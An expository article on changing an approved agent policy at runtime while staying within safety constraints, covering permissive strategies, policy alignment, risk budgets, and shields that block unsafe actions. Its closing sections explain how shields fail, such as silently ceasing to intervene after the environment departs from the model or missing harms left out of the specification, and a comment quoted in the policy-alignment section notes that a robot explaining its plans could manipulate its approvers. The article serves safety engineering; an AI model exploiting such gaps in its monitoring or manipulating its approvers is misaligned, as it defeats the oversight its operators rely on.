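# Adapting an approved policy at runtime under safety constraints

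## What is approved, what changes at runtime and what can be guaranteed

Adapting an approved policy at runtime means changing an agent's behaviour after people have examined and accepted it, while staying within what they accepted. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a software assistant built on a language model. Its approvers examine how it behaves in the situations they can think of, but in use it encounters others. The approved behaviour may fail at the task or do harm in those situations, but nobody has checked any new behaviour the agent works out. Control engineering, reinforcement learning, game theory and formal verification have all produced methods for adapting at runtime, with quite different kinds of guarantees.

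More testing beforehand reduces the problem but probably cannot remove it. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, argue that deployed agents will inevitably meet situations in which no course of action satisfies every rule, order, norm and goal at once. Some contradictions are visible in the rules as written, and designers can settle those in advance. Others arise only from circumstances, when two coherent rules need the same fuel or the same ten minutes, and there are too many possible combinations to list.

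### States, actions and policies

The usual model of an agent's problem is the Markov decision process. Take a robot that carries medicines from a pharmacy to a clinic. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's position, its battery charge, the time and which streets are open. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as driving on, turning or waiting. After each action, the environment (everything other than the robot that affects the outcome, including people and other programs) moves to a new state. The chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* is written *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and each step is given a numerical score called the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption, stated in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014), that once the state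 is known, earlier history does not help predict the future.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action. Its value in a state is the average total reward the agent earns by following it from that state onward. An episode is one run from start to finish, which here is one delivery.

The robot's approved policy is to take Mill Street to the clinic, a twelve-minute trip. One morning a barrier blocks the street. There are three other routes: a lane past a school (fifteen minutes), a path through a park (eighteen) and the edge of a main road (ten). Picking one of them would be a refinement, a change to the approved policy computed at runtime for the situation the agent has reached.

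Nobody foresaw the barrier, which can mean two things. The robot's model may include the state "Mill Street closed", but the approvers never checked what the policy does there. A neural network produces some output for any camera image, whether or not anyone has checked that case. Or the model may have no such state, so the software classes the barrier as a parked van and the robot waits for it to drive off. The second case is worse, because all the approvers' checks assumed there would be no barriers.

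### Forms of approval

The strictest approval covers one exact policy, which has the advantage that the behaviour in use is the behaviour the testers saw. At the barrier, though, the policy prescribes "drive on", which the robot cannot do. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) cites the risk that a prescribed action is unavailable as a reason to give up prescribing a single action. Unless somebody wrote "stop and call the pharmacy" into the policy for blocked streets, the robot has no approved move.

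A looser approval gives a set of allowed actions in each state. The approvers might accept both the lane and the park at the Mill Street junction, and the robot then takes whichever is open. They cannot check the sets one state at a time, however. Suppose they also allow the robot to turn back from either route. Each move is harmless, yet a robot that keeps turning back never reaches the clinic. Milani Fard and Pineau therefore value a set-valued policy Π by the worst choices it permits:

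$$Q^{\Pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \min_{a' \in \Pi(s')} Q^{\Pi}(s',a')$$

Here *R* is the average immediate reward, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula adds the immediate reward for action *a* to the average value of what follows, assuming that every later choice is the worst one in the allowed set. To find this worst-case value, they reverse the sign of the reward and solve the result as an ordinary Markov decision process. They had doctors in mind, who might want to choose among several nearly equal treatments. In a web-navigation experiment, people given hints of this kind outperformed both people alone and the computer alone.

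*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) applies the same idea to actions that become unavailable at runtime. It calls an approval of this form a multi-strategy, which is sound if every way of choosing among the allowed actions satisfies the specification, whatever the environment does. In its worked example, which is similar to the delivery robot's situation, a robot moves between four locations, a second robot may impede it when it heads east, and the specification limits the expected number of moves to five. The robot takes 3.5 moves on average if it goes south first and then east, and 5 if it goes east first and then south. Both routes meet the limit, so the multi-strategy allows both first moves. If one becomes unavailable, the robot takes the other, and the original proof still applies.

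After that first move, though, the same multi-strategy allows only one action in each location on the way, so a blockage there leaves the robot with no allowed action. A set of allowed actions helps only where the approvers left at least two in it. For this reason, Dräger and colleagues assign a penalty to each action a multi-strategy forbids and search for a sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. They prove that this search is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time.

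A third kind of approval sets a floor on performance, such as delivering the medicines within thirty minutes on at least 95% of trips. The robot may then choose any route, including ones nobody has reviewed. The main road is the fastest of the three, and a floor based only on delivery time gives the robot no reason to avoid it. The approvers must either include everything they care about in the performance measure or combine the floor with one of the other forms of approval. They also rely on the robot to estimate how a new route will perform before driving it.

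Approvers can instead set a maximum distance from a baseline. A limit of 150 metres might permit the lane and exclude the park. Researchers more often measure the distance between action probabilities, which works badly when a street is blocked. If the approved policy always drives straight on and the limit lets the robot shift only 5% of the probability to other actions, the robot will still head for the barrier at least 95% of the time. Such limits suit gradual improvement better than sudden obstacles. A small distance between policies can also lead to a large difference in results, because one changed turn can put the robot on a different road for the rest of the trip.

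In the last form, the approvers approve a procedure for making changes, but not the specific changes. The robot's procedure might be to plan the shortest route on pavements and paths, avoid the school before nine o'clock, and stop and call a dispatcher if no route remains. At the barrier, following this procedure leads the robot to take the park path, which the approvers never saw. Jones and colleagues outline a general procedure for conflicts between rules. The agent recognises that the conflict is new, identifies its type, gathers information that might be relevant, and proposes and compares courses of action. It then carries one out while monitoring whether the conflict has been resolved.

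One of their simulations brings out the weakness of approving a procedure on its average results. A drone ship under urgent orders to return to port learns, 20 nautical miles out, that a sailor has gone overboard. It has fuel to go back about 10 miles. Over 1,000 simulated runs, a rule that weighed rescue against return gave what looked like a sensible balance, and in some runs it turned the ship towards port after the vessel had already spotted the sailor. A variant that always completes a rescue once the sailor is in sight performed nearly as well overall. Approvers who saw only the totals would have had little reason to prefer it. (Jones and colleagues did not survey people about these cases; they take it as evident that abandoning a spotted sailor is unacceptable, which seems fair.)

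These forms can be combined. For example, a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, can restrict an agent to a set of allowed actions but otherwise leave it free to plan. Similarly, a regulator who accepts a change-control plan approves both a procedure and limits on what the procedure may produce.

### Approving policies instead of learning values

No list of routes or rules covers every case. One alternative to lists is to teach the robot what people value. Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018), a post first called "policy approval", argues that this would leave something out even if the teaching succeeded perfectly. Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research group, wrote the post after a conversation with the researcher Stuart Armstrong.

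Let *U*<sub>H</sub> be the person's utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for them, and let *P*<sub>H</sub> and *P*<sub>R</sub> be the probabilities that the person and the robot assign to outcomes. A value-learning robot chooses the action that maximises the expected value of *U*<sub>H</sub> under its own probabilities, *P*<sub>R</sub>. Under Demski's proposal, the robot uses *P*<sub>H</sub> instead, so it takes the action that the person would want it to take, given the person's own beliefs and the evidence the robot has.

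A value learner and a policy-aligned robot can act differently when the robot's beliefs differ from those of the people it serves. Suppose the robot calculates that the building site behind the barrier is empty and safe to cross, while its approvers would think the crossing very likely to end badly, and there is no time to settle who is right. Both the robot and its approvers want the medicine delivered and nobody hurt. The value learner crosses, but the policy-aligned robot does not, because the people it serves would not want it to. Demski grants that a good value learner might have arranged to consult people beforehand, but thinks the policy-aligned robot does the right thing even if it hasn't consulted anyone.

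The second part of the argument is that behaviour may not reveal a person's probabilities and utilities separately. A person who ignores some possibility may think it very unlikely or may care very little about what happens in it, and their choices look the same either way. Work by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker shows that probability and utility can trade off in this way without changing any decision. A robot has to separate the two if it needs *U*<sub>H</sub> alone, but not if it only needs to know what the person would prefer it to do.

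The main objection in the comments is that the robot may know more than its owner. If it has worked out tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, it should buy the ticket, even though its owner, unaware of the calculation, would call that a waste of money. Demski replies that the owner's opinion of the robot matters. An owner who considers it well calibrated about lottery tickets will favour a policy of buying when it is confident, so it buys, while an owner who has found it unreliable has good reason to want it to abstain. The same commenter also objects that copying what a person would approve "won't let you exceed human intelligence". Demski answers that people can approve of methods whose results they could not have produced, such as a planning program they trust or an algorithm whose predictions they rate above their own.

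That answer only moves the difficulty, since people may trust the wrong program, as Demski concedes. The commenter also observes that if the robot wins approval by explaining its plan, its explanations can change the standard the robot is supposed to meet, which makes manipulation possible. Another commenter proposes a compromise in which the AI acts on human values under its own beliefs but asks for clarification whenever its choice departs too far from what the person would have approved.

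The dispute seems to be about what counts as success for the robot. The commenter who raised the lottery ticket would be content with an AI that had the true values and a perfectly accurate picture of the world, even if it could not justify that picture to anyone. Demski thinks people would have no reason to trust such an AI, and might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. Someone deciding whether to let a robot improvise at a barrier is in the same position, so the argument is more convincing as an account of approval than of the ideal helper. It is still a thought experiment about a person with coherent beliefs and preferences, both of which the robot has to estimate.

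Demski dropped the first title because it sounded too much like an older idea, approval-directed agents. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after long consideration and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than policies. The objection has some merit, since "get the medicine there safely" is shorter than an instruction for every junction in town. Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* replies that the two complement each other, because inferring what people want can be a step towards predicting what they would approve.

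### What the environment may do

Any promise about a refinement rests on some assumption about how the environment behaves. The assumptions in use fall roughly into the following types.

| Environment | The delivery robot's version | What a guarantee can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary | Someone places barriers wherever they delay the robot most | The worst that could happen, within the moves the model gives the adversary |
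| A known random process | Each street closes on 2% of days, and the robot has the figures | Averages and probabilities computed from the model |
| An unknown but fixed process | Streets close at steady rates, which the robot estimates from past trips | Estimates whose margins of error shrink as trips accumulate |
| A drifting process | A building boom makes closures more common each month | Recent data, plus some limit on how fast the rates change |
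| Parties who respond to the agent's policy | Thieves or cyclists adjust to the robot's habits | A model of how those parties react |

An adversarial guarantee holds for any behaviour of the environment that the model allows. In the four-location example of Dräger and colleagues, the second robot may move in any way, but the model fixes the probability that it holds up the first. If that probability is wrong, the limit of five moves can fail even when the second robot isn't acting adversarially.

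Telling the types apart from inside a single trip is hard. A robot could meet the same single barrier under a fixed 2% closure rate or on the first day of a building boom. Milani Fard and Pineau explicitly assume that transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, as does much of the field. That assumption fails in a further scenario from Jones and colleagues, where a drone ship chooses which of several merchant vessels to defend from pirates, using estimates of how likely each attack is to succeed. A memo then arrives saying that merchant ships of all sizes are getting water cannons, a reasonably effective defence. If the drone ship cannot update its estimates, it makes the same choices as before.

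The pirates belong in the table's last row. Because the drone ship has been effective, they switch to launching four attacks at once, and it can stop only one. A worst-case analysis could have covered this if it had included simultaneous attacks, but an estimate from past raids could not, because the ship's success changed how the pirates attack.

Demski gives a cleaner example in the comments. A predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the money, and $10 if it predicts that the AI will take everything. An agent that treats the contents as already settled takes everything and gets $10, while an agent whose policy is to take half gets $500. A commenter replies that a value learner with a better decision theory could also get the $500, so the worse result may be due more to treating the environment as fixed than to learning values. The example matters for runtime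 refinement because a robot that always takes the park path at 8.15 can be easy to rob, even if that path is the best choice on each morning considered separately.

### What a guarantee can promise

An absolute guarantee sets a fixed standard, such as delivery within thirty minutes. A relative guarantee requires performance no worse than the approved policy's. On an ordinary morning the relative guarantee is often easier to give, because the approved policy has a record to compare against. At the barrier it can mean very little, because if the approved policy would wait there until evening, almost any plan that gets the medicine through does at least as well on delivery. The absolute guarantee can become impossible to meet. When every open route takes forty minutes, no refinement can deliver within thirty, so the approvers should have specified in advance what happens then.

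*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. The largest division is between constraints on an average and constraints that must hold with certainty. Suppose the approvers allow the robot 60 seconds on the carriageway per delivery. A limit on the average would let the robot spend ten minutes there on one delivery in ten if it stayed off the carriageway on the other nine, whereas a limit that must hold with certainty would keep every delivery to 60 seconds or less. Wachi and colleagues note that the stricter kind usually reduces performance.

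Constraints also differ in whether they apply to each step or to the whole episode. A rule of at most 30 seconds at a time on the carriageway accepts three stretches of 25, 20 and 20 seconds, but their sum of 65 breaks the limit of 60 for the trip. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn the second kind of rule into the first by tracking the budget that remains. Leaving out discounting, with ξ for the whole budget, *c*<sub>h</sub> for the cost of step *h* and η<sub>h</sub> for what is left before it:

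$$\eta_0 = \xi, \qquad \eta_{h+1} = \eta_h - c_h, \qquad c_h \le \eta_h \ \text{at every step}$$

After the first two stretches 15 seconds remain, so the robot must not take the third. A planner that starts with the full 60 seconds at each obstacle can break the rule over the whole trip, even if every plan it makes satisfies the rule. Risk accumulates in the same way. If each of twenty replans carries a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state, the chance for the episode can be as high as 20%, and is about 18% if the chances are independent.

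A guarantee is weaker still when it covers only the total over many episodes, since good episodes can offset a disastrous one. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) instead requires a performance floor in every episode, because a robot learning to walk should not be damaged on any attempt.

If the robot chooses the park today, it is replanning within an episode, and tomorrow it starts from the approved policy again. If it rewrites its stored policy so that it always takes the park, the change persists and raises two further questions. One is when the guarantee begins. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms with whole-episode budgets are usually designed to be safe once learning has converged, whereas those with per-step limits are typically designed to be safe during learning as well. If an agent never stops learning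 in use, the first kind of guarantee may never take effect.

After the policy has changed, "no worse than the approved policy" could refer to the original policy or the latest version. If each update may perform up to 5% worse than the version it replaces, ten updates can reduce the robot's performance to about 60% of its original level without breaking the rule. Comparing each update with the original policy prevents these losses from accumulating, but it requires estimating how the original would perform now, on streets where it no longer drives the robot.

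## Restricting the agent's actions with a shield

Given a precise rule and a model of the environment, a computer can check that no sequence of allowed actions ends in harm, which people can't do by hand for more than a few states. The result can then run alongside the agent as a shield, limiting it to the allowed actions.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields from formal verification to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. An agent that is still learning tries many actions nobody has checked, and a planner may do the same in an unforeseen situation.

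### From a rule to a set of allowed actions

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers don't know, so an agent has to learn how to operate the valve so that the heater uses the least energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, even while the agent is learning, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

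The designers begin by writing these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The ban on overflowing is G(level < 100), where G means "at every step". With X for "at the next step", half of the valve rule is:

$$G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close}\big)$$

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. These are all safety properties, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it.

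A standard algorithm turns the formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads each observation and action in turn and enters an error state when something breaks a rule. The designers supply a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes roughly how the environment can behave. It must cover everything the real tank can do, but it can leave out anything the rules don't mention, such as energy use.

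The two automata together define a game between the environment and the agent. Each game state *g* pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction. The environment picks the next observation *l*, the agent picks an action *a*, and the game moves to next(*g*, *l*, *a*). For the tank, this game has 602 states. The algorithm starts from *F*, the set of game states in which no rule is broken, and repeatedly deletes the states from which the environment can force the agent out of the set:

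$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \text{next}(g,l,a) \in W_i \,\}$$

When a pass deletes nothing, the algorithm stops. The remaining set *W*, the winning region, contains exactly the states from which the agent can keep to the rules for ever, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield allows the actions that stay inside it:

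$$\text{Allowed}(g,l) = \{\, a : \text{next}(g,l,a) \in W \,\}$$

If the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second, two more litres could arrive, so the first pass deletes this state. The second pass deletes the state with 96 litres and two seconds to go, since it can lead to the first. The state with 94 litres and a closed valve remains after every pass because the agent can leave the valve closed. But the shield forbids opening the valve in that state, since doing so could lead to 96 litres with two seconds to go. The finished shield therefore blocks opening above 93 litres, a limit that isn't in the specification. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it means three seconds without inflow.

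The computation is efficient. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology, cites the classical result that the time needed grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. The difficulty is that the number of states multiplies with every detail the designers add to the model.

### Filtering choices or correcting them

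A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of allowed actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shields. A post-posed shield works with any agent, including one whose policy is already fixed, and the agent needs no information about the shield. A preemptive shield needs an agent that can accept a different list of actions at each step.

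Having a list of allowed moves helps a planner replan at runtime because it can build the whole route from those moves. Without the list, it may choose a route that depends on a forbidden move. When the shield replaces that move with "stop", the rest of the plan no longer fits the robot's position.

Correction also complicates learning. The agent proposes one action but the environment responds to another, so the designers must decide which one to credit. They can penalise the rejected action, which teaches the agent to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will. Or they can give the rejected action the reward its replacement earned, but then the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. Approvers should therefore approve the agent and shield as a pair, since a clean record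 with the shield is little evidence of how the agent would behave without it.

The choice of replacement action also matters. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Cano Córdoba instead chose replacements that kept the agent many steps away from any unsafe state. In a grid world where observations arrived late, this tended to reduce later interventions.

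### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of simulated task. In a nine-by-nine grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or standing on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A fifteen-by-nine grid had an opponent circling the centre. The shields for these grids took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute, respectively. Only unshielded agents received negative rewards, and shielded agents tended to learn faster. Part of this speedup probably comes from extra updates, because an agent that ranks three actions can revise its estimates for up to four actions in one step when the shield rejects all three.

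Penalties were a poor substitute for a shield. In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the reward that the other agents did. Penalties could also hurt agents that had a shield. In the larger grid, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones.

The second task was to drive a car clockwise around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. An unshielded agent improved over time but was still crashing at the end of the simulation, whereas a shielded agent that received no penalties for corrections learned faster and never crashed. In the water tank task, shielded and unshielded agents all found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

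The remaining task was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and avoids or destroys other objects. The specification required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and prohibited it from surfacing while it had enough oxygen and no divers. Shielding left the agent's score about the same and prevented violations of both rules. The agent received only images of the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers from the simulator. A physical robot has no such source, so these results provide little evidence of how well a shield works with faulty sensors.

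### Allowing a small risk

An agent can guarantee that the tank stays within its limits, but a car in traffic may have no action that rules out a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) notes that a ban on all risk can be impossible to meet, or can restrict an agent so much that it learns little. It gives a collision limit of 0.5% for a taxi as an example of a more sensible specification. A probabilistic shield calculates the risk of each action and blocks those that are too risky.

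The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, and the usual calculation assumes that it behaves as safely as possible. With *V*<sub>min</sub>(*s′*) for the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state *s′*:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_{\min}(s')$$

Suppose the delivery robot's park path runs beside a pond and the robot is one cell from the edge. If it moves fast, it slides over the edge with probability 0.1. Moving slowly carries no risk of sliding over, and the robot can always continue slowly. A worst-case shield assumes the environment controls whether the robot slides, so it forbids the fast move because it could lead out of the winning region. It would do so even if the probability were one in a million. A probabilistic shield calculates a risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 and, with a threshold of 0.15, allows the move.

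A fixed threshold like this can leave the robot with no allowed action, for example if the safest move available carries a risk of 0.2. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their shield allows action *a* if δ × risk(*a*) is no greater than the risk of the safest action. The safest action always passes this test, so the robot always has an allowed action. But at the pond the safest action has no risk, so for any δ above 0 this shield forbids the fast move, as the worst-case shield does.

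Cano Córdoba's version instead compares the chances of staying safe. The fast move has a 90% chance and the slow move a 100% chance, so his shield allows the fast move whenever it requires at most 90% of the best achievable chance. Both rules use relative thresholds, but one can allow an action that the other blocks, so approvers need to see the formula itself. Relative thresholds also become looser in dangerous states. In one of Cano Córdoba's examples, the best available action avoids harm with probability 0.75. The minimum allowed probability of avoiding harm is then 0.6 under an absolute threshold of 0.6, but only 0.45 under a relative threshold of 0.6.

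Jansen and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by removing everything from the model that doesn't affect safety. In their examples, they can leave out the tokens the agent collects, because collisions depend only on where everyone is. Rewards do depend on which tokens have been collected, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of tokens. The resulting models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. In the arcade game *Pac-Man* and in a warehouse with service robots, shielded agents had fewer violations, performed better and needed far fewer training episodes.

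Until recently, using such a shield took expertise in formal verification. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that computes shields and attaches them to standard reinforcement-learning software, and MiniGridSafe, a set of grid environments that are translated automatically into formal models. Computing the shield requires enumerating every state, which for now limits the tool to small problems.

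Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in their slippery-cliff environment, where an agent crosses tilted tiles beside lava and slips with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling in. They compared shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 against no shield, averaging over five runs for each. Both shields kept the agent away from the lava, and the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

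The other environment contains an adversary that can catch the agent, and here the threshold was zero. A shielded agent consistently avoided capture without first having to learn from being caught, and it soon learned to reach the goal. An unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and kept getting caught. The adversary only patrols a fixed route, but the formal model represents it as an opponent that tries to catch the agent, so the shield may have blocked moves that were safe against the actual patrol. Pranger and Könighofer don't measure the effect of this, but it evidently didn't stop the agent from doing its task.

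### Risk over a whole episode

At the pond, the threshold of 0.15 allows a fast move every time the robot considers one. If the path has ten such cells and the robot moves fast at each of them, the probability that it ends up in the water is:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Every move passed the test, and every risk calculation was correct if the robot behaved as safely as possible after that move. But the robot then made another fast move, and the shield repeated the calculation without accounting for the earlier ones.

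Cano Córdoba shows that the gap can be arbitrarily wide. In his example, one action either causes the harm or returns the agent to the state it started from. If the chance of harm is 5%, a shield that requires 95% of the best achievable safety still allows the action, and an agent that keeps choosing it is certain to cause the harm eventually.

Lowering the threshold doesn't really solve this. To keep the risk over ten moves to 15%, the limit for each move would have to be about 1.6%. That limit would forbid all fast moves, even on a trip where the robot needs only one and the total risk would be 10%.

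A better approach is to give the agent a risk budget for the episode, like the budget for time on the carriageway. With a budget of 0.15, the first fast move uses up 0.10 and the shield forbids the second. *RECREG* (2026) proves more generally that if the limits for the individual steps, ε<sub>0</sub>, ε<sub>1</sub> and so on, add up to no more than ε, then the probability of a violation over the whole run is also at most ε. The proof assumes a backup policy that already meets the overall limit from the starting state. It relies on the fact that the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, which makes the step limits slightly cautious. At the pond, the risk *x* still available after one successful fast move satisfies 0.1 + 0.9*x* ≤ 0.15, so *x* can be as high as about 0.056, instead of the 0.05 left by subtracting 0.10 from the budget.

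The shield now has to keep track of the risk already taken, which makes the model larger. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a guarantee for the trained agent as a whole, but it uses more states and actions than the original problem, which may slow learning. *ProSh* (2025) also adds risk to the state, though its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate. Other designs are faster but give only the weaker guarantee. For example, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) "ignores accumulated past risk" to keep the computation tractable. "At most 1% risk" in a description of a shield could mean per step or per episode, so approvers should ask which.

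### The largest safe set as an approved policy

A worst-case shield allows every way of keeping to the rules that is safe throughout the model, whereas hand-written lists of allowed actions usually omit some. Cano Córdoba proves that such a shield never interferes with an agent that already satisfies the specification, meaning one that stays inside the winning region. A stricter shield would block some agent that needed no correction, and a looser one would let some agent reach a state from which the environment could force a violation.

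This makes the set well suited as an approved policy. The approvers examine the specification, the model and the shield software once. After that, the planner can be a neural network, a route-finding program or newly downloaded software, and it can change during a trip. Every allowed action leads to another state in the winning region, where at least one allowed action is available, so safety doesn't depend on the planner having a consistent plan. When the barrier blocks Mill Street, the robot can switch partway from one route to another and still have approval for each move, provided the model covers such barriers.

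This kind of shield assures the approvers only that certain things will never happen. The robot that keeps turning back never leaves the winning region, so the shield does not intervene. A shield could enforce "deliver eventually" by forcing the delivery at some point, but Cano Córdoba shows that minimal interference is then impossible in general, because whatever moment the shield picks, it will overrule some agent that would have delivered one step later. Performance therefore needs a separate requirement, such as a deadline, which makes lateness a violation at a definite moment.

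When a specification limits the probability of harm, there may be no largest safe set. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example. An agent's first action takes it to one of two places, each with probability 0.5. Each place has a reckless action that is certain to cause harm and a careful one that avoids it, and the specification limits the total probability of harm to 0.5. An agent that is reckless in only one place, whichever it is, stays within the limit, but an agent that is reckless in both is certain to cause harm.

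A shield that allows both of the acceptable agents must allow the reckless action in each place, so it also allows the third agent. It can't distinguish these agents during a run, because it observes only the place the agent reached. The shield therefore either blocks some agent that is safe enough or fails to guarantee the limit. Planners can no longer be mixed freely in this setting, since combining two acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one.

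Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as badly as possible in branches the shield doesn't observe. This guarantees that the limit holds, but in their experiments the shield permitted the same actions as a worst-case shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in those branches and tracks the risk taken so far. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gives a weaker guarantee. Saturated shields fall between these two. They guarantee that the limit holds and can't allow any more policies without breaking it.

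A problem usually has many saturated shields, and someone has to choose one. In the example, the approvers would have to decide in which place to permit recklessness. Heck and colleagues' method can also build a shield during use, adding permissions as the agent tries actions. The total risk stays within the limit, but the permissions granted can depend on the order in which the agent tries those actions. Approvers who accept such a shield are therefore approving a procedure for granting permissions.

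### How shields fail

A shield deadlocks when it allows no action. A correctly computed worst-case shield can't deadlock as long as the environment behaves as modeled, because each state in the winning region has an allowed action for every possible observation. If the starting state lies outside the winning region, the designers learn before deployment that the rules can't be met. A shield with an absolute risk threshold can deadlock in use. TempestPy then allows the least risky actions, which keeps the agent moving but suspends the threshold, so operators should at least log each occurrence. A shield can also fail less obviously, by allowing the agent only to wait. The robot then stands at the barrier until evening without breaking a rule, and operators can detect the problem only from the delivery times.

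An overly cautious shield intervenes often, and the agent performs poorly at its task. Heck and colleagues point out that a worst-case shield blocks any action with even a tiny probability of leading to harm, which can rule out most of the agent's actions. A coarse model has a similar effect. If the model allows every pedestrian to jump to any position within a second, the robot may never leave the pharmacy. To find the cause, designers can estimate the actual risk of the actions that the shield blocks most often. If nearly all of them have negligible risk, the worst-case assumption probably reduces performance more than it improves safety.

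A shield can stop intervening when the environment does something the model excludes. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the agent counts as having won the game once a mismatch occurs. The shield then allows every action from that point on. On a monitoring screen, the absence of interventions could look like good behaviour. The shield can detect the mismatch, so designers can have it trigger an alarm or hand over control.

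A shield cannot raise an alarm about a harm that its specification leaves out. The rules for *Seaquest* covered oxygen and surfacing but not collisions, so the submarine could hit an obstacle without breaking a rule. A gate on a language-model agent's tool calls can miss harms in the same way. The shield's log would contain no violations, and the people responsible would learn of the harm only from another source, such as an accident report or a complaint.

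## Keeping the agent safe when the model is wrong

Even a complete specification protects people only if the model behind the shield is accurate. Suppose the designers estimate a 10% chance of sliding into the pond, but wet leaves have raised it to 30%. The shield calculates correctly from the wrong estimate and permits a move it should block. Designers can prepare for such errors by building uncertainty into the model and updating it with new data, or by keeping a simple, already checked controller ready to take over.

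### Assuming the worst value in an interval

The 10% has to come from somewhere. Say engineers drove the robot fast along a mock-up of the pond's edge 200 times, and it slid over 20 times. The estimate is 0.1, but a true probability of 0.08 or 0.13 could easily have produced the same count. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin of error that holds whatever the true probability is. For *n* trials and an accepted chance of error δ, here 5%:

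$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{400}} \approx 0.096$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.004 to 0.196. With a threshold of 0.15, a shield that uses the estimate permits the fast move, but one that uses the upper bound forbids it. If the robot kept sliding over at the same rate, the engineers would need about 740 trials before the upper bound fell to 0.15.

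*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from intervals of this kind. It uses a tighter formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives about 0.062 to 0.1502 for the pond. The shield would still forbid the move, but only by a small margin.

Their proof treats the environment as an adversary that can pick any probabilities inside the intervals, and can pick differently at every step. The agent has a budget for the probability of harm, and it decides in advance how much of that budget to carry into each state its action might lead to. Write *y* for the present budget, *v*(*s′*) for the budget the agent would have in state *s′*, and 𝒫(*s*, *a*) for all the sets of probabilities the intervals allow. Leaving aside agents that choose at random, the shield allows action *a* if:

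$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s') \le y$$

Each *v*(*s′*) must be at least the risk that remains in *s′* when the agent acts as safely as possible in the worst-case environment. In the water that risk is 1. With an upper bound of 0.196 on the probability of entering the water, the sum is at least 0.196, so a budget of 0.15 doesn't permit the fast move, however it is divided.

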